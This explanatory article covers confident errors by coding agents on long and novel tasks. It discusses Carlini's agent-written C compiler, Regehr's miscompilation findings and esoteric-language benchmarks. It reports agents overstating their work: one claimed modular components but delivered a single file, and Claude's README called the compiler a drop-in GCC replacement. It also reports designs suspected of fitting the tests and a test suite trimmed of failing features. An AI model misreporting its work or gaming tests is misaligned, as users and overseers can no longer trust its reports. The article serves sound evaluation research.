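# Confident errors in long and novel programming tasks done by language models

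## What it means to delegate programming to a language model

Delegating programming to a language model means describing a program in ordinary words, leaving the model to write and run the code unsupervised, and receiving the result. Programmers first used language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to complete a line or draft a function while they watched. As of late 2026, people delegate whole features to them, and sometimes whole compilers and databases. Most of the code they get back works, but some of it looks finished and is wrong, and the model delivers it without any sign of the error.

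### One run, from request to report

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read and edit files, run commands and decide when it is done. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and test feedback. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the harness lists the available tools in the prompt. When the model's reply contains a request to use one, the harness extracts the request, executes it and adds the result to the conversation. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation back every time.

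Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its agent Claude Code, gives a small example of this loop. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model requests the test command, the harness runs it, and three tests fail. The model reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. This time all three pass. The model then reports, without requesting another tool, that it fixed the bug and that the tests pass. This ends the run, because the harness treats any reply without a tool request as final. Bigger jobs take dozens of tool calls and end the same way.

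The model decides when the work is finished. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this for OpenAI's agent Codex. The main output is often the code on the user's machine, but every turn ends with a message to the user, which means that the agent considers the work complete.

The person who delegated the task now has the changed code, the output of any tests the agent ran, and the agent's summary. The summary is the easiest to read but the weakest evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript (the full record of a run) from the outcome (the state of the world afterwards). If a booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Coding agent fundamentals*, 2026 slides from a University of Texas course, makes the same point with a quiz question about what to inspect first when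 an agent reports that a change is complete. One choice is the agent's closing sentence, and another is the diff (the line-by-line list of changes) together with the test output.

The harness affects how good the work is. The slides cite an experiment in which the software company LangChain changed the harness but not the model. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The change that helped most was a rule that the agent must run a check before declaring itself done. Under the old harness, the agent had reread its own code, decided it was fine and stopped.

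### What counts as right

Whether a program is right depends on what it is meant to do, which a specification states in prose, tests or formal logic. Sion and April (2026) stress in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that a program can satisfy its specification fully and still not do what people want, because the specification left something out or assumed something false about where the program would run.

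Checking a program against its specification takes an input and an oracle, which is anything that can judge the output. An oracle may be a proof checker or a reference implementation, meaning an existing program whose behaviour people accept as correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. They note that, in general, no oracle can be both.

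Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of numbers, returning the same numbers in ascending order. The agent writes one line of Python, `sorted(set(xs))`, which turns the list into a set and sorts the set. It tests the function on [3, 1, 2], on [9, −4, 0], on a list with one number and on the empty list. Every test passes. But a set holds each value only once, so the function turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] without giving an error message.

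Adding a million random lists to the tests would not necessarily help. An oracle that checks only that the output ascends accepts [1, 2] even when that is the wrong output. In Barr and colleagues' terms, that oracle is complete but unsound. A better one would also check that each number occurs equally often in the input and the output, or would compare the output with that of a trusted sorting function run on the same list. Without an automatic oracle, a human has to judge the outputs by hand, which is slow and expensive.

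Even with a perfect oracle, a passing test shows only that the tested case works. Dijkstra said in his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer* that testing is good at showing that bugs are present but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains an exception: if a function has finitely many possible inputs, trying them all proves it correct. That is practical for a function of two 8-bit numbers, which has 65,536 possible inputs, but not for a function of a list of ten 32-bit numbers, which has about 10^96.

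Tests that the agent writes itself can also repeat its misreading of the request. Suppose it wrongly concludes that the user wants each number once. It will write code that drops duplicates, and it may well write a test that expects [1, 2] from [2, 1, 2]. The code then passes the test, but both are wrong. Sion and April treat this as a common-mode failure, in which two things made from one misreading go wrong on the same inputs. They argue that it can happen without cheating or carelessness. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the same misreading, for instance by looking at the first agent's code.

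For this reason researchers grade agents with hidden tests, which the agent never sees. In the benchmark that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, built, the agent starts from a requirements document, an interface description and an empty workspace, and the harness withholds the acceptance tests until the agent submits. The benchmark also checks the tests themselves: a reference implementation must pass them, and incorrect implementations must fail. Sion and April define the evaluation gap as the difference between two probabilities:

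Δ = Pr[the program passes the visible tests] − Pr[the program passes the hidden tests]

A positive gap means that visible success overstates correctness. The agent's own tests can be a poor guide to the hidden ones. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that change over several stages, compared attempts at the same stage of the same task. Attempts that ended with the agent's own tests passing had a mean pass rate of 52.9% on the hidden tests for the requested behaviour, compared with 47.9% for attempts that ended with them failing. The comparison covers only the 161 cases in which some attempts ended with passing tests and others with failing ones.

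### Three kinds of confident error

A confident error is a wrong result presented as correct or complete, with no warning to the person who receives it. If an agent hands over the faulty sorting function but says that it didn't test repeated numbers, the error is ordinary and fairly harmless.

The most common case seems to be **wrong code that the agent believes is right**. Every sentence in the agent's report may be true, because the agent did write the function and its tests did pass. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) set a realistic task for two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. They gave each agent a working data table written for the web framework React and asked for an equivalent library in another framework, Angular. They told the agents to check their work against the original and to stop when they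 believed it was complete and correct. In the six runs without access to the 222 hidden tests, the finished libraries failed between 33 and 74 of them. The agents had written unit tests, but these never exercised the table the way a user would. In one run the agent considered testing in a real browser but decided that the unit tests covered the logic. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, call a submission a silent miss when the agent presents it as done although it fails its hidden tests, and the agent is never told that it failed.

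An agent can also **misstate how likely the code is to be right**. For example, it might say there is a 99% chance that the sorting function handles every list. One failure doesn't refute that estimate, because a 99% claim should occasionally turn out false. Checking the agent's confidence requires comparing many estimates with how often they come true, and the match between the two is called calibration. If the agent gives each of 100 programs a 95% chance of working and only 70 work, its confidence was too high, even for the 70 that worked.

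**A false account of what was done** is different because the agent's own record contradicts it. The agent writes that it tested lists with repeated numbers, but the transcript contains no such test. This is called an overclaim. One of Ma and colleagues' agents reported that it had finished a table with standalone building blocks for sorting, selection and resizing, but it had delivered a single application file of 1,758 lines and no library directory.

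Researchers sometimes draw these lines in different places. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studies "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task although the state of its environment shows otherwise. The term covers both honest mistakes and invented accounts, because Advani compares the agent's claim with the outcome and not with what the agent did. This is sensible for counting failures, but the difference matters for preventing them, since reading the transcript exposes a claim to have run tests that were never run but does not help with a bug that the agent never noticed.

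### Long tasks and novel tasks

Two kinds of difficulty make confident errors more worrying, and people easily confuse them. A task is long-horizon when it would take a skilled person many hours or days and its later steps depend on earlier ones. Thirty unrelated bug fixes that fill a week are not a long-horizon task, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 very long tasks, on which an agent's attempt averages 27.2 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A conversation that long doesn't fit into a single call to the model. Bolin explains that Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter substitute once it passes a set size, so late steps depend on a condensed version of early ones.

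A task is novel when the training data contains no close examples and no reference implementation exists. Lacking both is much worse than lacking one, because examples help a model write the program and a reference implementation helps anyone check it. Ma and colleagues' table had no exact Angular counterpart for a model to have memorised, but the React original defined all of its intended behaviour, so the task was not novel in this sense.

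The length of a programming task and its novelty can vary independently. Writing a compiler for the language C is a very long task but a very familiar one. When Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, set agents to write one, he had large existing test suites and an established compiler, GCC, to compare against. A ten-line program in a language that someone invented last week is short and novel. A compiler for that language is both long and novel, and the person who delegates it has the least to check the result against.

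Even very capable agents have these limits. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real reported problems in popular Python projects, rose from 40% to over 80% within a year. In 2026, Cuadron and Gupta tested ten agents on requests drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. When given one request at a time, the agents completed 95% on average. On chains of 20 requests on the same code, with nobody checking in between, the average pass@1 (the probability that a single attempt succeeds) was 51%, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 66.7%. Four models completed no more chains under three other harnesses, whereas changing the harness did help in LangChain's experiment.

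Success rates are still lower on harder tasks. In a June 2026 study by Desai and colleagues, frontier agents solved fewer than 30% of the 20 tasks. *LoLBench* (2026) gives agents design proposals of about 5,000 words for software systems that average 2.4 million lines. Agents completed at most 34% of the tasks, even with a map of the relevant files and a description of the interfaces to build. A failure rate of one in twenty on single requests is low enough that a user stops checking the work, which is a problem when the next request builds on the last.

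### Why compilers and type checkers raise the stakes

A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions a machine can run. It may rewrite the program freely as long as the observable behaviour stays the same. *Compiler correctness* (Qiu, 2024) gives the example of a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to 10, which a compiler may replace with the single instruction to return 55. A miscompilation occurs when a compiler silently produces a program that does something its source code does not allow. For example, a compiler might replace division by two with a faster operation that shifts the binary digits one place to the right. The results agree for positive whole numbers, but for −7, division in C gives −3 and the usual shift gives −4. This compiler would pass every test that halves positive numbers, but it would put an error into every program that halves a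 negative odd number. Programmers would not find the error by reading their source code.

A type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects operations on the wrong kind of value, such as adding a number to a customer record. Type soundness guarantees that an accepted program cannot make the errors the checker is meant to rule out. One bad rule is enough to break this guarantee. Suppose the checker lets a program pass a list of numbers to a function that accepts a list of anything. The function may add a word to the list, which is legal there, and the code that passed the list will later try to sum a word. The checker has accepted each step, and programmers who rely on the guarantee will have left out the checks that would have caught the problem.

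Experts make such mistakes too. CompCert's *Context and motivations*, a page about a C compiler with a correctness proof, quotes a study in which Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs for two and a half years. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently generated wrong code for some valid input. The page adds that this hardly matters for everyday software, because the bugs a compiler introduces are negligible next to those already in the source. That judgement is about compilers that have been used for years, and it does not apply to one that an agent has just written.

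## A C compiler written by sixteen agents

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published the source code of a C compiler written by a team of agents and described how they wrote it. Compiler specialists and bloggers then tested it on their own programs, so outsiders know in some detail where it goes wrong.

Carlini gave the job to 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then a brand-new model. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they read 2 billion tokens, wrote 140 million and cost just under $20,000. They had no internet access. The result, Claude's C Compiler (CCC), is about 100,000 lines of Rust code. The agents wrote roughly 1,400 tokens for each line of the finished program, so most of their output must have been tool requests, notes and code that they later replaced.

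Carlini used the project as a benchmark and had already tried it on earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. For Opus 4.6, he asked for a compiler that was compatible with GCC, optimised its output and could compile the Linux kernel. He specified a few points of the design but not how to implement them.

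### How the agents shared the work

Carlini did not leave it to the agents to decide when the work was done. His harness was a shell script that started a session with a fixed prompt, waited for the session to end and started another one, without limit. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of what it was doing, work out what to do next and carry on until the result was perfect. (One agent did get out, by accidentally killing the shell process that ran its loop.)

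Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with a private copy of the code. It claimed a task before starting by adding a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git blocked the later claim, and its agent had to pick another task. After finishing, the agent merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted its claim file. The next session began in a fresh container with only the written record of earlier sessions, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive notes on their progress. No agent directed the others. Each usually took whatever looked like the next obvious problem, though Carlini gave a few of them standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

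Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests. He was not checking the code as the agents wrote it, so they would build whatever passed the tests, and he wanted the tests to be "nearly perfect". He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents making a new kind of mistake. He also adapted the tests to the model. They printed only a few lines, because long output would fill up the conversation. The agents would otherwise spend hours running tests, so he added a quick mode that ran 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got a different sample but kept the same one between runs, so it could notice when a change broke something that had worked before.

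Outsiders can't easily tell how much Carlini's guidance helped the agents. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that the prompts are unpublished. In a newsgroup post, *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's LLM generated C compiler*, Hebisch (2026) adds that the prompts presumably drew on Carlini's attempts with earlier models, and that the agents faced only smallish tasks with specific tests to pass.

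The agents relied heavily on those tests. Shape of Code counts 351 source files and puts the success rate of language models on coding benchmarks at about 90% at best. If each file had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 351 right would be about 1 in 10^16. The agents got as far as they did because they tried again when a test failed, but nothing prompted them to fix errors that no test caught.

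### GCC as the reference

Once CCC passed 99% of the test suite, each agent took a different open-source project, such as SQLite or Redis, and tried to get it to compile. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel. The kernel is one huge program, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, each fixed it, and they overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini worked around this problem by using GCC as an oracle. His new harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the kernel worked, CCC had compiled its files correctly. If it broke, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again.

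*CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the compiler, counted 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of Linux 6.9. Suppose CCC compiles 256 of them, GCC compiles the rest, and the kernel crashes. The harness then switches 128 of the 256 to GCC. If the kernel now starts, the fault is in those 128 files; otherwise it is in the 128 that CCC still compiles. If only one file is at fault, eight rounds of halving find it. Each agent started with a different random selection of files, so the agents found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. Some pairs of files failed only when CCC compiled both, and Carlini needed a more elaborate search to find them.

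An agent can use this method to locate a fault only if the fault stops the kernel from working. If CCC compiles a function incorrectly but the test never calls that function, the file passes.

### What CCC could build

Carlini reports that CCC can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It compiles SQLite, Redis, PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's torture tests.

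Carlini also lists the compiler's gaps. An x86 computer starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows at most 32 kilobytes for the code that runs there. CCC's version was more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles this part instead. The agents had only begun to write an assembler, which turns a compiler's output into machine code, and a linker, which joins the pieces into one program. Both were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks on every change. He tried hard to remove the limitations, but several remained.

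The agents described their work more favourably than Carlini did. In the project's README file, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, Claude wrote that CCC "works as a drop-in GCC replacement". Carlini wrote that it was "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler". The only paragraph in the README written by a human warns that nobody has validated the code and that the documentation may contain false claims. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the README's first example, a program that prints a greeting, did not compile on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu because CCC could not find two standard header files.

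*CCC vs GCC* appeared on 8 February, three days after Carlini's account. CCC compiled all 2,844 kernel files without an error, but linking them failed with 40,784 errors. Carlini's use of GCC's assembler and linker may explain why his kernel started and this one didn't. CCC did produce a working version of the database SQLite, which returned the same results as a version compiled with GCC.

A second tester, in *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), wrote small programs to test memory layout, recursion, function pointers and edge cases in floating-point arithmetic. In the programs that tested for a correct answer, CCC and GCC agreed to the last printed decimal. A user who had tried only these programs would have had good reason to trust CCC.

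### Slow programs

The SQLite benchmark took 10.3 seconds when SQLite was compiled with GCC with optimisations switched off, and 2 hours and 6 minutes when it was compiled with CCC. CCC accepts the usual flags for faster code, but it produces an identical program whichever one the user picks.

A single query accounts for about 98% of those two hours. GCC's version answered it in 0.047 seconds, while CCC's took 7,432 seconds, about 158,000 times as long. *CCC vs GCC* attributes this to CCC's version repeatedly copying values between the processor's registers and memory, which makes each step about four times slower, and to the program's larger size, which slows it further. It argues that the delay compounds over the query's roughly one billion steps.

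Slower steps cannot be the whole explanation. If every step takes ten times as long, a billion steps also take ten times as long, not 158,000 times. No processor core could run a database's main loop a billion times in 0.047 seconds, so GCC's version must have answered the query in far fewer steps. CCC may have miscompiled the part of SQLite that finds the faster method, without making the answers wrong. The benchmark compared only results and times, which aren't enough to establish whether this happened.

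Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* gives a better idea of the usual slowdown. The article is satire, written as revolutionary propaganda for AI, but it reports detailed measurements of the eight programs in the SPEC CPU2017 benchmark suite that are written entirely in C, run on recent Arm, AMD and Intel processor cores. On average, CCC's versions lost more than 70% of the performance of GCC's, so they took over three times as long. The least affected program lost just under 35%. Some programs executed more than ten times as many instructions as GCC's versions.

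One of the eight is a version of GCC. When compiled with CCC, it crashed consistently on the Arm core but completed some runs on the other two. A user would at least notice a crash or a program that takes two hours.

### What random programs exposed

Wrong output is harder to notice. A report on the project's GitHub page listed 14 miscompilations in 101 programs from Csmith and 5 in 101 from YARPGen, two tools from John Regehr's research group that generate random C programs for testing compilers. Regehr (2026) took little interest in CCC until he saw these results, and then decided to find out how wrong it was.

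Regehr ran YARPGen and CCC in a loop. Each time CCC miscompiled a program, he used a tool to shrink the program to a few lines, then gave it to OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test. He does not program in Rust and gave Codex no guidance beyond the short programs and two reference compilers, GCC and LLVM.

One of the short programs stores 3357492005 in an unsigned 32-bit variable `a` and then computes `b = a / (long)3`. An unsigned variable cannot hold negative numbers, and a `long` on 64-bit Linux is a signed 64-bit number. Under C's rules `a` must become a `long` before the division. A `long` has ample room for the value, so nothing changes:

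3357492005 / 3 = 1119164001, remainder 2

The variable `b` is a signed 32-bit integer, and 1119164001 fits into it. But the 32 bits that store 3357492005 can also stand for a negative number. In a signed 32-bit integer, any pattern that would be 2147483648 or more if unsigned stands for that number minus 2^32. If a compiler treated `a` as signed, the calculation would go like this:

3357492005 − 4294967296 = −937475291

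−937475291 / 3 = −312491763, remainder −2

Regehr does not give CCC's wrong output, so −312491763 is only an example of what this kind of mistake can produce. The program would finish and print a number with no sign of an error. Every test with a value of `a` below 2147483648 would pass.

One of the eleven bugs that Codex fixed matches this example. To divide by a fixed number, CCC used a shortcut that works only for values that fit into a signed 32-bit integer, but it also applied the shortcut to many unsigned values. Half of all unsigned 32-bit values are too large for the shortcut.

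In another bug, CCC ignored conversions to a smaller type when it tried to work out in advance which way a branch would go. Converting 256 to an 8-bit integer, for example, keeps only the lowest eight bits, which are all zero, so the result is 0, which C treats as false. CCC could count such a condition as true, and the program would then take the wrong branch. CCC also mishandled minus signs in front of unsigned constants. In C, minus an unsigned 8 wraps round to 4294967288, but CCC could treat it as −8.

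Going by Codex's summaries, ten of the eleven bugs involve the width or sign of an integer. Seven were in parts of the compiler meant to make its output faster, though that output was still slower than what GCC produces with optimisation switched off. Regehr calls the bugs basic, mostly the kind a programmer makes by not reading the C standard carefully. He doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC.

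After the eleven fixes, he left YARPGen running overnight. It generated about 200,000 programs, and CCC miscompiled none of them. He then did the same with Csmith and again found no miscompilations. If a tool's programs are roughly independent random samples, 200,000 without a failure means the failure rate is below about 1 in 67,000, with 95% confidence. The rate for Csmith in the GitHub report had been about 1 in 7.

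Regehr was impressed that Codex managed this with so little help. Codex went badly wrong once, when a program he had shrunk carelessly contained undefined behaviour, an operation for which the C standard prescribes no result. The program had no correct output, but Codex tried to fix the compiler anyway. Regehr noticed and discarded the change. He does not know whether the other fixes are good beyond seeming to work.

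### Did the agents only fit the tests?

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code in mid-February. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called it real progress. He was impressed that the agents had kept a large system coherent, with parts that fit together and design documents that explain them. He compared CCC to "a competent textbook implementation", something a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project.

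Lattner also thought that the agents had an easy subject in one respect, because compilers have a conventional structure that textbooks and open-source projects document well, and it is clear whether a compiler works. CCC's internal design closely resembles LLVM's, and he believes that Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He saw nothing new in the design. Hebisch is more doubtful that Claude copied, since there are only so many sensible ways to organise a compiler and combining borrowed parts would change them. However, the first version's lexer, which splits source code into words and symbols, reminded him of a textbook.

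Lattner's main criticism was that several design choices seemed intended to pass the tests, where a human would have built something more general. He predicted that CCC would not generalise well beyond its test suite, and thought the project's reported bugs already supported this prediction.

Regehr had the same worry, writing that the compiler could easily have been so specialised for its original tests that its design could never handle C in general. But eleven repairs were enough for the programs that his tools generate. If the design had been that specialised, each repair would have exposed another problem, or Codex would have had to rebuild large parts of the compiler. Regehr found all eleven bugs with YARPGen. After the repairs, he found no more with Csmith, although it had exposed more failures than YARPGen in the GitHub report. This is evidence against a design made of special cases.

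Lattner's prediction did accurately describe what the agents delivered, though. CCC passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites but miscompiled 14% of the Csmith programs. The evaluation gap, as Sion and April define it, is about 13 percentage points for the Csmith programs and 4 for the YARPGen programs. These figures are rough because random programs are a different kind of test from the suites.

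Regehr's tools also leave a lot of C untested, and he expects more bugs there. The tools generate only valid programs, so they cannot test whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Chips and Cheese tried a program with incompatible types, which GCC refused to compile but CCC turned into an executable. Building Linux or SQLite never requires a compiler to reject anything, so that part of the agents' testing gave them no reason to make CCC reject invalid programs.

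CCC also accepts the keyword `_Atomic` but treats the variable it marks as an ordinary one. Programmers use the keyword so that two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) can safely update the same variable. Without that protection, a program that counts events in two threads could miss some of them, and no single-threaded test would reveal the problem. Claude listed this limitation in the README. Regehr's evidence doesn't cover the crash on the Arm core either, since the two processor-specific bugs among his eleven were both in the code for x86.

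Most likely, the agents' overall design was sound, but they corrected only the details that their tests covered. Regehr could fix the remaining errors easily because he had two random program generators and two excellent reference compilers, which is more than most people who receive a program from an agent will have.

### Later compilers by other models

Opus 4.6 has had several successors, and writing a compiler has become much cheaper. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a C compiler that agents running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote in 123 hours. It consists of 219,676 lines of Rust, and the model's tokens cost $44.38, about a 450th of what Carlini spent. The project was less ambitious than Carlini's because it covered only x86 processors and its largest reported tests were programs such as SQLite, not the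 Linux kernel.

Csmith exposed silent errors here as well. Of 100 programs, 61 passed at first, 29 did not compile, six were miscompiled and four timed out. After repairs, 93 passed. The other seven timed out under both the new compiler and Clang, so they were inconclusive. A later version still passed all 93. But the agents had made their repairs using these same 100 programs, so Regehr's overnight runs, which used new programs each time, are much better evidence that few bugs of that kind remained.

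An apparently better result from the same project came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which took over a compiler written by another model, GLM 5.2, and finished with it passing all 1,820 tests. The list had started with 1,870 tests. Some of the 50 missing tests were removed for good reasons, such as being meant for a different processor, but others tested features that the compiler did not support. Huang and colleagues document these changes and caution that the final scores refer to different sets of tests.

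Stronger models don't always avoid silent errors either. *js262 faceoff* compares models on writing a JavaScript engine, a program that runs the code in web pages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.9%, and 92.8% with a more elaborate harness, which put it above the established engine QuickJS-NG. GPT-5.5 scored 45.7%. In a separate benchmark of six programs, GPT-5.5's engine compiled every program cleanly but ran them all incorrectly, without an error message.

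*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) tackled the parts that CCC had left to GCC. A single agent running Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a small operating system together with the assembler, C compiler and linker that build it. The compiler is 3,109 lines long and handles a reduced form of C. GCC compiled the first version of these tools, which then compiled their own source code to produce a second version. The second version compiled the same source code to produce a third, which was identical to the second, byte for byte.

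The agent found and fixed 113 defects, 57 of them in the compiler. Forty-five of the 113 produced no error message. In one case, the compiler read the code for a backspace as the letter b, so typing b in the finished system deleted a character.

Even after the tools had reproduced themselves exactly, the compiler still divided unsigned numbers as if they were signed, much as in Regehr's example. The tools' own source code evidently never depended on the difference. But a monster-fighting game that the agent wrote for the system depended on it, because the game picked each move by dividing a random number and taking the remainder. When the number was 2147483648 or more, the game looked up a move that did not exist, showed a garbled name and dealt absurd damage. The bug was discovered only during play.

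## New and unfamiliar programming languages

The agents that wrote Claude's C Compiler worked with familiar languages. C is more than fifty years old, textbooks explain how to compile it, and the agents had seen plenty of Rust, the language they wrote the compiler in. For most programming languages, a model has far less to learn from. For a language that is still being designed, it has nothing to learn from and no working implementation to test its programs on.

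### Programming in languages that hardly anyone uses

People invent esoteric programming languages as jokes or puzzles and rarely write useful software in them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five of them to test how well models program in languages they have barely seen. Brainfuck has eight commands, such as moving along a row of cells or changing a cell by one. Befunge-98 arranges its commands on a grid, and a program can run up, down, left or right. Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda programs do everything by applying functions to other functions, and Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play. In May 2026, the code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. AI companies also have no commercial reason to add extra training in these languages.

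The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four levels. An easy problem might be to add two numbers, a medium one to implement a simple cipher, and a hard one to count the primes up to some limit. The extra-hard problems need classic algorithms, such as one for finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A model solves a problem only if its program prints exactly the right output in all six tests. Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. The best of them solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript.

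Sharma and Chopra tried five prompting methods, and for the esoteric languages the prompt always included the language's documentation. In the simplest method, the model wrote one program from the documentation and the problem alone. The second added three solved examples. The third ran the program, showed the model what had gone wrong and let it try up to five times. The other two also allowed five rounds. In one, a second model commented on each failure, and in the other, separate model calls planned the algorithm, wrote the code and criticised the result.

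GPT-5.4 had the highest score in any language, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 when it could see its errors and retry. The best scores in the other languages were 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. The models solved only easy problems. Solved examples raised the average by 0.8 percentage points, and the extra model calls helped no more than showing the model its errors.

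GPT-5.4 failed in different ways in different languages. When it had only the documentation, 70–100% of its programs in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare broke the language's grammar and never started. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% had grammar errors, while 35–60% ran normally but printed the wrong answer.

In Brainfuck, for example, the loop `[->+<]` adds the number in the current cell to the next one. It subtracts one, steps right, adds one, steps back, and repeats until the current cell is zero. If the model writes `[->>+<<]` instead, the number is added one cell too far to the right. If the first two cells contain 2 and 3 and the program then outputs the second cell, the result is 3 instead of 5, with no error message. Slight familiarity with a language may therefore be more dangerous than none, because users can at least tell that something is wrong when a program doesn't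 start.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference between the two groups of languages to the amount of training data. But by their own count, GitHub has more projects in Whitespace (125) than in Befunge-98 (86), so rarity cannot be the only reason Whitespace was so hard.

### The same problems with tools

By June 2026 agents had nearly solved the benchmark. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session, and it could run its programs any number of times and reuse files from earlier problems. It had three submissions per problem to the hidden tests, which returned only the number of tests passed. Both studies tested GPT-5.4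 and Kimi K2.5, so their scores are the easiest to compare.

| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, best prompting method | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

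No model had previously solved anything in Whitespace, but it turned out to be the easiest of the four languages. The six agents' averages ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4, although their scores on SWE-bench Verified are within seven points of one another.

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it themselves, though nothing in the prompt suggested this. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests. In Python, an agent can name each cell and write the code for an operation such as multiplication once, so it no longer has to remember which cell the program is pointing at.

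Sharma and colleagues then repeated the test but banned generators, which cut the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 still solved far more than the five it had solved in the first study. The two studies differ in several ways, but the chance to run and debug code over a long session probably explains most of that increase.

Weaker agents did not achieve the same success when given a description of the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description. It solved 64 when given a library of working Python helper code that contained no solutions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library.

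Feedback also works in languages with a serious purpose. ITPro reports that the researcher Minda Li raised GPT-5's success rate in Idris, a research language with a strict type checker, from 39% to 96%. Li's system flagged the model's errors and let it try again. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* compared four techniques for languages with little training data and found tool calling particularly effective.

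### Missing practice or poor reasoning

The subtitle of *EsoLang-Bench* describes it as an evaluation of "genuine reasoning", and this description has some merit. Brainfuck's rules fit on a single page. A model that knows how to count primes in Python and is given these rules has everything it needs to work out the same program in Brainfuck. If it still fails, it seems to depend on patterns it has seen before, and it can't derive much from the rules alone.

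But the same model, GPT-5.4, solved almost every problem three months later under different working conditions. The first study mostly measured whether a model can write long, fragile code with at most five chances to see it run. A good Python programmer who had to write Brainfuck on paper would probably do badly too, for lack of practice and a computer rather than because of poor reasoning.

The second study measures something closer to reasoning. The strong agents noticed that writing programs by hand was failing and turned the problem into one they could solve in a familiar language. A written description of this approach made no difference to the weaker agents, so they were not just missing the idea. Sonnet 4.6 could not build the helper code, and Haiku 4.5 could not make much use of it even when it was finished. More practice in Brainfuck might have helped both, but that would not explain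 why some agents managed without it.

Sharma and colleagues cannot see what the companies trained their models on, so they do not claim that the languages were new to the models. Their results are also limited to short, standard problems in languages with an interpreter that shows exactly what a program does. Under these conditions, a rare language is now a small obstacle for the best agents. An agent that cannot run its code or check its answers is in a situation more like that of the first study.

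### COBOL, Fortran and other working languages

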